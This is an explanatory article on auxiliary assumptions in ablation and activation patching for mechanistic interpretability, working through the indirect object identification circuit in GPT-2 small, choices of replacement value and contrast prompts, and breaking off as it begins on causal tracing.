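# Auxiliary assumptions in ablation and activation patching experiments

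## What ablation and activation patching do, and what a test of a circuit assumes

Ablation and activation patching are methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. In both, the researcher changes part of the network's internal activity while it runs and measures how the output changes. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activity so that it no longer carries information about the current input. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the component's activity with the activity it had on another input. Researchers usually conclude that the component matters for the behaviour under study if the output changes a lot, and that it doesn't if the output hardly changes.

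Researchers use both methods to find and check circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. The circuit hypothesis is that claim, including a stated role for each part.

Interpretability researchers can measure and change every variable in a network with perfect precision, which, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. Unlike a biologist who destroys a piece of tissue, they can be sure they changed the part they meant to change. They can still be wrong about what the resulting change in output means, because that depends on background assumptions the experiment does not check.

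### The parts of a transformer

The networks studied here are transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token's position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as the sum of one vector for the token (its embedding) and one for its place in the text. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Components affect one another only through this stream, so researchers say a component "reads from" it and "writes to" it.

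Two kinds of component do the writing. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and a head with a high weight on some token "attends" to that token. It then takes a weighted average of what it reads and writes a transformed version at the current position. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and moves nothing between them. For a single layer the arithmetic is

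stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and converts it into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions, apart from the rescaling. It therefore seems natural to ask how much each head contributed to an answer, and to expect that removing the head will take away only that contribution.

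### Indirect object identification

Much of the work on these methods uses as its test case a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit's task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

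They scored the network mainly by logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time, but this is a lenient measure because a third word could still score higher than both names. The average probability of the correct name was 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model on the same task. The gap probably comes from what each study counts as a right answer.

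A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and answering with the remaining name. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
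| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
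| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At the end of the sentence, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until somebody ablates the name movers |

Some of these roles have more evidence behind them than others. The name movers' average attention weight on the indirect object was 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

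For the S-inhibition heads, the question was what they pass on about John. It could be the name itself, or it could be the place where the name first stood. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered sentences, in which the name, the place or both pointed the wrong way. A simple sum fitted the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Here "place" is 1 when that signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed. "Name" takes the same values, plus 0 for an unrelated name. Most of the signal is thus a pointer to a position in the sentence. With both reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the network's output favored John by about as much as it had favored Mary. Wang and colleagues report that they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and that they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads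 attend where they do.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and found that 87 percent of the logit difference remained. The share of behaviour that survives such a test is the circuit's faithfulness. They left the MLP layers in place during this test. When they knocked out every MLP layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so their hypothesis covers which heads perform the task while the MLPs are running and is not a complete account of how the network does it.

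### A patching experiment, run by run

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the same network, using two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the contrast prompt (called "corrupted" in many papers) is an altered version of the clean prompt. For IOI, the contrast prompt might replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

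1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the network on the clean prompt and stores the activations of its components.
2. In the contrast run, the researcher runs it on the contrast prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the network processes the contrast prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, say head 9.9, the researcher overwrites its output with the stored one. All later components then work from the altered stream.

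The size of the effect is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

effect = (patched score − contrast score) / (clean score − contrast score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference between Mary and John is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the contrast run and −1.4 in the patched run. The patch has closed 2.1 of the gap of 7 between the clean and contrast runs, so its effect is 0.3. An effect of 1 would mean that patching one component had fully restored the clean behaviour. Repeating the patched run for every head shows at which heads the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

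An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit with a narrower version, path patching, which changes what one head passes to one chosen target and holds the other heads at their original values. They worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that affect them directly, then the heads that affect those heads.

Denoising puts clean activations into a contrast run, and it shows that a component's clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts contrast activations into a clean run to find patches that break the behaviour, and it shows that the behaviour needs the component's clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against treating the two as mirror images.

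Their toy example is a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The contrast prompt is two random words. Denoising the head doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores it completely, because the neuron's stored activation already reflects the upstream computation. A researcher who only denoised would find the neuron and miss the head, whereas noising finds both. Denoising works better when two heads can each do the whole job alone. Noising either one then changes nothing, since the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer.

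Ablation needs no contrast prompt, but it does need a replacement value, and researchers have used several.

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over some set of inputs, the reference distribution.
- Noise methods use random numbers. In the best-known version, the researcher adds them to the embeddings of the key words, which makes a contrast run without anybody having to write a contrast prompt.
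- Resample ablation inserts the component's output on another input from the reference distribution, so noising is one form of it.
- An optimised constant is a fixed value that a search procedure picks because inserting it harms the output as little as possible.

### What a failed prediction shows

If a circuit hypothesis predicts that some ablation will wreck the behaviour, and the behaviour survives, it does not follow that the hypothesis is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book. According to *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990), he had already stated the central idea in an 1894 article.

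Duhem gives an example from optics. Franz Neumann held that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener derived from this that two crossing beams should produce light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands and declared Neumann wrong. But his derivation also relied on a good deal of other optics, including the assumption that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with the result if potential energy is the measure instead.

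Let H be the hypothesis, P the prediction, and A1 to An the auxiliary assumptions, which are the background claims outside H that are needed for P to follow.

If H, A1, A2, … and An are all true, then P is true.

P is false.

So at least one of H, A1, A2, … and An is false.

Logically, the experiment shows only that there is an error somewhere in the group. As Duhem wrote, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us."

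Duhem meant this as a point about physics and thought the reasoning much simpler in physiology. His example was a physiologist who cuts the anterior root of a spinal nerve, expecting part of the body to lose movement but keep sensation. That is an ablation experiment, which might suggest that the reasoning is also simpler in work on neural networks. Geiger and colleagues are similarly optimistic. They write that, given perfect access to the network, claims about its structure can meet the highest standard of falsification.

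Perfect access removes the assumptions about whether the instruments work, but leaves the others. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must judge an illness from its effects on the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel. A researcher can inspect any attention head on its own, but the prediction under test is about what the whole network does without that head, so the researcher faces the doctor's difficulty. Duhem restricted his argument to physics, but later philosophers mostly dropped that restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a hypothesis about what a gene does, which nobody can test without assuming something about what the other genes are doing. Testing a hypothesis about an attention head requires similar assumptions about the rest of the network.

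Mechanistic Validity's *philosophy of science*, a web page on standards of evidence for claims about networks, applies the argument directly to ablation. When an ablation has little effect, the component may not belong to the circuit, the kind of ablation may be unsuitable, or the prompts may not engage the mechanism. This list is correct but incomplete, as a worked example shows.

### One prediction and what it needs

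If the eight backup heads are left out, the IOI hypothesis is that three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence and so put Mary's logit above John's. The obvious prediction is that ablating these heads will destroy the behaviour. The logit difference is a sum of contributions, and the name movers supply the part that favours Mary. Subtracting that part should leave a difference of around zero, or below zero, since the negative name movers contribute in the opposite direction.

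For the drop to follow, and to count as support for the hypothesis when it comes, all of these have to hold:

- A1: The replacement value takes out the information about Mary and does nothing else. It must not carry a leftover preference for Mary, or introduce one for John.
- A2: The reference sentences differ from the clean prompt in the right respect. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over IOI sentences would have preserved whatever all IOI sentences share, such as the fact that one name occurs twice.
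- A3: The harm comes from losing the name, and an equally large disturbance at the same place, with the name left intact, would not have done as much.
- A4: The altered network does not arrive at "Mary" by a dormant pathway, a route that is inactive on ordinary text. There may be no real sentence on which these heads produce their average outputs, so the later layers could be working on something quite unlike their usual input.
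- A5: The other components go on contributing what they contributed before. The subtraction treats every other term in the sum as fixed.
- A6: The logit difference is a fair measure of the behaviour. It leaves out every word except two, and it can fall because Mary's logit went down or because John's went up.
- A7: Whole attention heads are the right pieces to remove, and the average over the sampled prompts is a good estimate of the effect. If the copying is spread thinly over parts of many heads, then "ablate the name movers" does not pick out the mechanism.

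The direction of the error depends on which assumption is false. If A4 or A5 is false, the behaviour can survive even though the hypothesis is true, which makes a good circuit look bad. A3 is not used to derive the drop, but it matters once a drop occurs, because without it a network that breaks under any disturbance would seem to confirm whatever hypothesis was being tested. If A1, A2, A6 or A7 is false, the result can mislead in either direction. For example, a replacement value that still partly encodes Mary would hide a real effect, and one that pushes the model towards John would exaggerate it.

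Wang and colleagues ran this experiment, and the prediction failed. With all three name movers knocked out, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated the path patching on the damaged network and found that other heads, the backup name movers, were now doing the copying. They therefore attributed the failed prediction to A5 rather than concluding that the name movers had nothing to do with moving names. They also changed the hypothesis by adding eight of the backup heads to the circuit. The 5 percent drop alone would not have justified rejecting A5 or enlarging the circuit, but the second round of patching did, because it tested A5 separately.

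## The value put in place of the removed activation

Attributing the damage from an ablation to lost information relies on assumption A1, that the replacement value removes the information and does nothing else. But a transformer has no way to represent a missing component. Later layers process whatever values replace the component's output, and a zero or an average affects them as any other output would.

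### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into deletion, the harm from losing information about the current input, and spoofing, the harm from information that the replacement value adds. The added information may fit a different input, so that the network responds as if it had received that input. It may also conflict with the information in other components, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

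Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x′, in which one component alone determines the label. They measure loss by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible network would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the component's output for x′ while the network processes x, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The network has lost the same information about x in both cases, so all the loss beyond 0.69 comes from spoofing.

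### A worked example

Spoofing does not require an activation from the wrong input. A constant can do it too, and some common measures won't show it.

An invented network must answer "plus" or "minus" according to whether a property s of the input is +1 or −1. Each value occurs half the time. Component A outputs 6 when s is +1 and 4 when s is −1. Component B outputs 2s. The network adds the two outputs and subtracts 5 to get a score, and it answers "plus" if the score is positive. The score is 6 + 2 − 5 = 3 when s is +1 and 4 − 2 − 5 = −3 when s is −1. The network is therefore always right, with a logit difference of 3 between the right answer and the wrong one.

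The table gives the results of ablating A. The loss is the KL divergence from the intact network's answers, and the score is the logit of "plus" minus the logit of "minus".

| Value put in place of A's output | Score when s = +1 | Score when s = −1 | Average logit difference | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 3 | −3 | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Mean, 5 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 100% | 0.03 |
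| Zero | −3 | −7 | 2 | 50% | 1.43 |
| Resampled, 6 or 4 at random | 3 or 1 | −1 or −3 | 2 | 100% | 0.08 |

Mean ablation and zero ablation each lower the average logit difference from 3 to 2. The network still answers every input correctly with mean ablation, but with zero ablation it answers "minus" to every input.

A's output is the sum of a constant 5, which the final subtraction cancels, and a ±1 that depends on the input. Mean ablation removes only the ±1. Zero ablation also removes the 5, and the uncancelled −5 then shifts every answer towards "minus". This raises the logit difference to 7 on half the inputs and lowers it to −3 on the other half, for an average of 2. Replacing A's output with any constant a gives a logit difference of 2 + s(a − 5), which also averages 2. Accuracy stays at 100 percent only if a lies between 3 and 7.

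The average logit difference happens to measure deletion correctly here, since A supplied 1 of the original difference of 3. The fall in accuracy under zero ablation is entirely due to spoofing, because component B still carries enough information to answer every input correctly.

### The best constant

Li and Janson call a method total ablation if the replacement value, which may be random, is statistically independent of the input. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from an independently drawn input are all total. They call patching from a contrast prompt partial ablation, because the inserted activation still depends on the clean prompt. They also count Gaussian noise as partial.

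Two total ablations of the same component remove the same information, all of it. If one does more harm than the other, the loss of information cannot explain the difference. Li and Janson therefore look for the total ablation that does the least harm, which they call optimal ablation. It replaces the component's output with the constant

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

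Here M(X) is the full network's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output when a replaces the component's activation, L is the loss, again KL divergence, and E is the average over the task's inputs.

No total ablation does less harm than replacing the component with the constant a\*. If g(a) is the average loss when the constant a replaces the component, then g(a\*) ≤ g(a) for every a, by the definition of a\*. A total ablation draws its replacement value A by a rule that ignores the input X. Because A is independent of X, the inputs on which A equals a are a fair sample of all inputs, so the average loss on them is g(a). The overall loss is therefore the average of g(A) over the possible draws, which can't be below g(a\*) because no value of g is.

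The proof fails for partial ablation, where the value can vary with the input. For instance, leaving the activation untouched gives a loss of zero. In the worked example, the best constant is the mean, 5. In a real network, nobody can calculate the best constant directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The true minimum loss may be somewhat lower than the one they find.

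"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares the methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and MLP layer separately. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of that under zero ablation, 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 percent of that under resample ablation. The differences are larger when the loss is averaged over all components, at 0.0584 for zero ablation, 0.0559 for resampling, 0.0405 for the mean and 0.0035 for the optimal constant. On these figures, a better constant would have avoided most of the damage that researchers measure with the usual values.

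### Whether the excess is all spoofing

Li and Janson go further and write that the excess over the optimal loss is "*entirely* caused by spoofing", but this does not follow from the proof. The proof shows that some constant does less harm, but not why. The constant may give later layers less misleading input, or it may help them in a way the original component never did.

Suppose the worked example is changed so that component A outputs two numbers, s and a constant 1, and the network multiplies B's output by the second. The intact score is s + 1 × 2s = 3s. Mean ablation inserts 0 and 1, for a score of 2s. This replacement introduces nothing false, since it only removes s and keeps the 1 that A always outputs. But the constants 0 and 1.5 give 0 + 1.5 × 2s = 3s, which restores the original score by amplifying B's output. Optimal ablation would find those constants and give a loss of zero,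 which would imply that A contributes nothing. By Li and Janson's rule, the whole loss under mean ablation would then count as spoofing, although all of it is due to deletion.

Something like this can happen in a transformer because the network rescales the residual stream before using it as each layer's input. A constant that cancels an irrelevant part of the stream therefore makes the rest count for more. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may also bring out mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found are a reason to doubt this, since GPT-2 small evidently does keep heads that contribute little until others fail.

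Their loss compares the ablated network's output with the full network's output rather than with the correct answers. This limits the problem somewhat, because a constant doesn't score better by improving the network beyond its original performance. It can still score better by compensating for performance lost when the activation was removed.

Contrast prompts offer some evidence of how much of the excess is spoofing. Their activations are not tuned to help the network, and they should clash less with the rest of the computation than activations from a random sentence would. Li and Janson replaced the names in each IOI sentence with other names and patched from the result. For the median component, the optimal loss was 88.9 percent of the loss under this method. The two methods avoid spoofing in different ways and nearly agree on a typical component, so most of the excess there under zero,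 mean and resample ablation is probably spoofing. However, patching from a contrast prompt is only a partial ablation, and the information it leaves in place also lowers its loss.

The agreement does not extend to the components with the largest effects. The average loss under contrast patching was 0.0296, more than eight times the average under optimal ablation, so the two methods must differ widely on a minority of components. Spoofing could explain the gap, since contrast activations from a head that copies names would push the model toward a wrong name. The tuned constant might also be compensating for what the head did. The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations, and circuit hypotheses are usually about the components where the methods differ.

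Li and Janson also cite the hand-built IOI circuit as evidence. When they replaced everything outside it with optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size that a search found had a loss only 29 percent lower than the hand-built one. With the other replacement values, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85 percent lower. They argue that because the hand-built circuit came from careful study of the network, a measure that rates it as nearly the best for its size is probably more accurate. But a lenient measure would also narrow the gap between a good circuit and a mediocre one. Testing a circuit means replacing many components at once, which gives tuned constants more opportunity to lower the loss. As a precaution, Li and Janson trained one constant per component, because they thought training one per connection might add to the network's computing capacity.

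### Circuits that pass with one value and fail with another

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a circuit's score can move when only the replacement value changes. The paper tests circuits for IOI and for the docstring task, in which a small transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. It scores faithfulness so that 1 means the circuit matches the full network's average margin for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than a network with everything ablated. (Wang and colleagues' 87 percent for the IOI circuit is on a different scale.) Two of the search methods in the table are ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, and EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

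| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, built by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, found by EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Docstring, built by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, found by ACDC (129 connections) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, found by EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

A researcher who required a faithfulness of 0.8 would accept the hand-built IOI circuit under mean ablation and reject it under resampling, but would do the reverse for the docstring circuits that the searches found. Neither replacement value is always stricter, so researchers can't correct for the choice by assuming that one is. The optimal constants don't always give the highest faithfulness. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns KL divergence, whereas faithfulness is a ratio of margins whose zero point depends on the replacement value.

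The replacement value also affects how many of the network's mistakes a circuit reproduces. On the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, the hand-built IOI circuit gave the same answer as the model 15.2 percent of the time under mean ablation, 40.6 percent under resampling, and 10.0 percent under optimal constants. The resampling figure is higher partly because the circuit made more errors overall. Under resampling, its agreement with GPT-2 small on the prompts that the model gets right fell to 91.2 percent.

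The most extreme results are in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which describes a way of training a network further so that a behaviour runs through fewer connections. During training and testing, every connection outside the circuit carries the activation from a contrast prompt. On a version of the docstring task with four candidate names, the final circuits scored 0.97 on Gemma-3-1B, 1.00 on Llama-3.2-3B and 1.00 on Llama-3.2-1B. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one on Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The circuits tested with mean ablation were not the same size as the final ones, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable.

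A network choosing at random among four names would score about 0.25, so a score of 0.00 means that the network consistently chose a wrong name. The averages may have pushed it towards one, which would be spoofing. Or, without the missing connections, it may have defaulted to a simple rule, such as always choosing an earlier argument. Either explanation is consistent with the score.

The extra training, which taught these networks to work with contrast activations in particular, can't fully explain their sensitivity to the replacement value. Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from networks without that training, when the circuits left out a comparable share of the connections. The circuits that withstood a change of value generally kept most of the network. This makes sense if each replaced connection adds a little spoofing, because when a very small circuit is tested, almost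 all of its inputs are replacement values.

Changing the replacement value does not always change the conclusion. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, looked for the attention heads that two Llama models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. Mean-ablating the circuit's heads in the larger model, about 52 of 672, cut accuracy by 53.9 percent, while ablating as many random heads outside the circuit cut it by 4.3 percent. When they repeated the tests with zeros, the scores for keeping only the circuit became more variable, but in both models removing the circuit still did more harm on average than removing any of the comparison sets. The removal test may have held up better because it replaces the outputs of only about 52 heads, while keeping only the circuit means replacing about 620.

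The replacement value also influences which circuit a search finds. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, ran a simpler gradient-based search with three replacement values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits' distance from the full network's behaviour was 0.03 with contrast activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75. However, the benchmark used contrast activations to score every circuit, which Mueller and colleagues say favours circuits found the same way. They also tried the search on a network that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where they could check the connections directly. On a measure where 1 is perfect, contrast activations scored 0.73, slightly below optimal constants at 0.77 and means at 0.78.

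### What each value is suited to

Zero ablation takes little compute and needs no reference data, but, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Training can make it neutral. In networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, later layers can learn to treat a zero as "no information". Li and Janson note that dropout also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does. Without dropout, zero ablation is safest for components whose outputs centre on zero.

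The mean is a suitable replacement for components whose effect on the output is roughly linear. Li and Janson show that if the effect is exactly linear, and its strength is unrelated to the component's own value, the mean is the best constant under squared-error loss. If later layers are strongly nonlinear, the mean can be arbitrarily bad. For example, a component that always outputs either −10 or 10 has a mean of 0, which later layers never otherwise receive from it. Mean ablation is also practical for ordinary text, where contrast prompts are hard to write. Nur'aini and colleagues averaged over equal numbers of examples of each sentiment so that the mean would not bias the model toward one answer. The information that mean ablation removes depends on which sentences are averaged, and the information that resampling adds depends on which sentences the new activations come from.

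Mueller and colleagues prefer contrast activations, which are taken from another input, to noise and constants because the component really produces them. Spoofing is still possible, since a realistic activation can come from the wrong sentence. These values suit the narrower question of which components carry the difference between two particular prompts, and they work best when the prompts match word for word except where they are meant to differ. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on a task with a single sentence template and much more on IOI, whose templates put different words at the same position.

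Optimal constants suit claims that a component matters, because if even the best constant seriously harms performance, the harm cannot be due to a careless choice of constant. Some spoofing may remain, since a component that always carries exact information may have no output that means "unknown". The method also requires a separate optimisation for every component or circuit, which Mueller and colleagues found became impractical as models grew.

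Cruder replacement values give better evidence that a component does not matter. The proof shows that if mean ablation does almost no harm by the chosen loss, the best constant does almost none either. The reverse does not hold, because a tuned constant may keep the loss small by performing part of the component's function. For the same reason, a circuit that keeps its behaviour when resampled activations replace everything else has passed a harder test than one that keeps it only when the replacements are constants tuned to preserve it.

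## The contrasting prompt and the reference data

Assumption A2 is that the replacement data differ from the clean prompt in the right respect. When a researcher replaces a head's output on the clean prompt with its output on a contrast prompt, the patch changes only what differs between the two outputs. If the head writes the same vector on both prompts, the patch has no effect, even if the network depends heavily on that vector.

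Mean ablation has the same limitation. Suppose that a head's output on every sentence in the reference distribution, and on the clean prompt, is the sum of a constant part c and a part v that varies. Then

output on the clean prompt = c + v(clean prompt)

replacement value = c + average of v

The ablation removes what is particular to the clean prompt and leaves c in place. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that copies names. Averaging its output over many sentences removes the particular name but keeps the information that the head is outputting a name.

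### What survives in an IOI sentence

The clean prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table lists several kinds of replacement activation and the information about that prompt that each one retains.

| Source of the replacement | Names in the first clause | Where the repeated name first stood | That one name occurs twice | That a name should come next |
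|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | kept | changed | kept | kept |
| "Mary" and "John" trade places throughout | changed | kept | kept | kept |
| The second "John" becomes "Alice" | kept | lost | lost | kept |
| Three new names, in one sentence or averaged over many | lost | lost | lost | kept |
| Average over general web text | lost | lost | lost | lost |

Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", Senthil Kumar replaced it with a third name, and Wang and colleagues used three new names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes its contrast as swapping the subject and indirect object names, which could refer to either of the top two rows.

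Those two rows can give very different results for the same heads. Wang and colleagues' formula for the S-inhibition heads was 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name, which gives a logit difference of 3.30 when both signals are intact. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", both signals reverse and the formula predicts −3.30. If the two names are swapped throughout, the repeated name still first appears in second position, so only the name signal reverses and the prediction is 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32. The predicted drop in logit difference is therefore 6.60 with the first contrast and 1.98 with the second.

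A contrast that changes only the second "John" cannot reveal some parts of the circuit. Information moves only forwards through the text, so all activations before the changed word are identical in the two runs. The previous token heads act at the token after the first "John", so patching them there has exactly zero effect, even though the induction heads use their output. A contrasting prompt with three new names would change the previous token heads' output and could reveal their effect.

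An average over general web text removes the most information, including the names, the repetition, the grammar of the sentence and the cue that a name comes next. A head that raises the probability of names in general, without favouring Mary over John, would matter under this ablation but would hardly matter if the average came from three-name sentences. Wang and colleagues wanted to preserve the grammar, so they averaged separately within each sentence template. The same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and an average across templates would have mixed the two.

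The contrasting prompt also has to change the answer if the aim is to find what produces the answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, can generate contrasting prompts automatically. Some of its strategies change the answer, such as replacing one named person or place with another, while others preserve it, such as paraphrasing. A pair of prompts with the same answer gives no usable signal for attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation to activation patching, so the toolkit warns users who try such a pair.

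### Noise and swapped words

Zhang and Nanda ran two versions of a denoising experiment to test whether it matters how a researcher makes the contrast run. In one, they swapped the key words for similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". In the other, they kept the words and added Gaussian noise to their embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

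Zhang and Nanda ran the test on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, and they used each in turn as the clean prompt. They restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped the subjects. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was always two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

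Noise exaggerates the peak in some experiments but not in others. On addition and subtraction problems in the larger model GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. A researcher therefore can't correct an old noise result by scaling it down.

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts in GPT-2 small. They altered the second "John", restored one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads. When they measured effects by logit difference, both methods detected heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 as helpful and 10.7 and 11.10 as harmful, and noise also detected 3.0. When they used KL divergence, noise missed 8.10 and 9.9 and marked 0.10 as harmful. All these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described,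 so the two methods disagree fairly little on this task.

The difference between the noise and swapping results was larger on another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Measured by logit difference, each method picked out five helpful heads, but only three heads were picked out by both. Noise also marked three heads as harmful that swapping did not.

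Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise causes such differences by putting the network off-distribution, in internal states unlike those it reaches on ordinary text. They offer evidence from IOI, which they call tentative:

- In head 0.10, a duplicate token head, the usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappeared with noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.
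- On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. With swapped names they kept the same pattern with the two names' roles reversed. With noise they divided their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.
- Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full effect with swapped names (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery) but only 0.49 with noise.

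The divided attention is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that can't detect which name occurs twice might split its attention between the names even if every part were working normally. A fairer comparison would use a prompt with "Alice" in the second clause, which removes the repetition without adding noise. The restoration result is harder to explain by the loss of information about the repetition. The clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads bring that information back. This was enough with swapped names, even though other parts of the network still carried the opposite signal, but it was not enough with noise, so the noise must have done something besides removing the information.

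On IOI, the choice of which words to alter mattered more than the choice between noise and swapping. Experiments that altered the second "John" missed at least two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. Zhang and Nanda then kept the second "John" and altered both names in the first clause, either by adding noise or by substituting two unrelated names. Measured by logit difference, both methods detected the same five heads, the three name movers and the two negative name movers. The S-inhibition heads, which had been prominent before, were no longer detected.

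When unrelated names fill the first clause, "Mary" no longer appears in the prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head's output brings back information about where to attend, but the model has no "Mary" to copy from the prompt. Only restoring a head whose stored output already contains "Mary" can bring the name back into the answer. A researcher who used only one of these contrasts would find half of the mechanism and might mistake it for the whole, which is why Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several.

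### Causal tracing after the re-test

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the noise method, which they call causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", then restored clean activations one place at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

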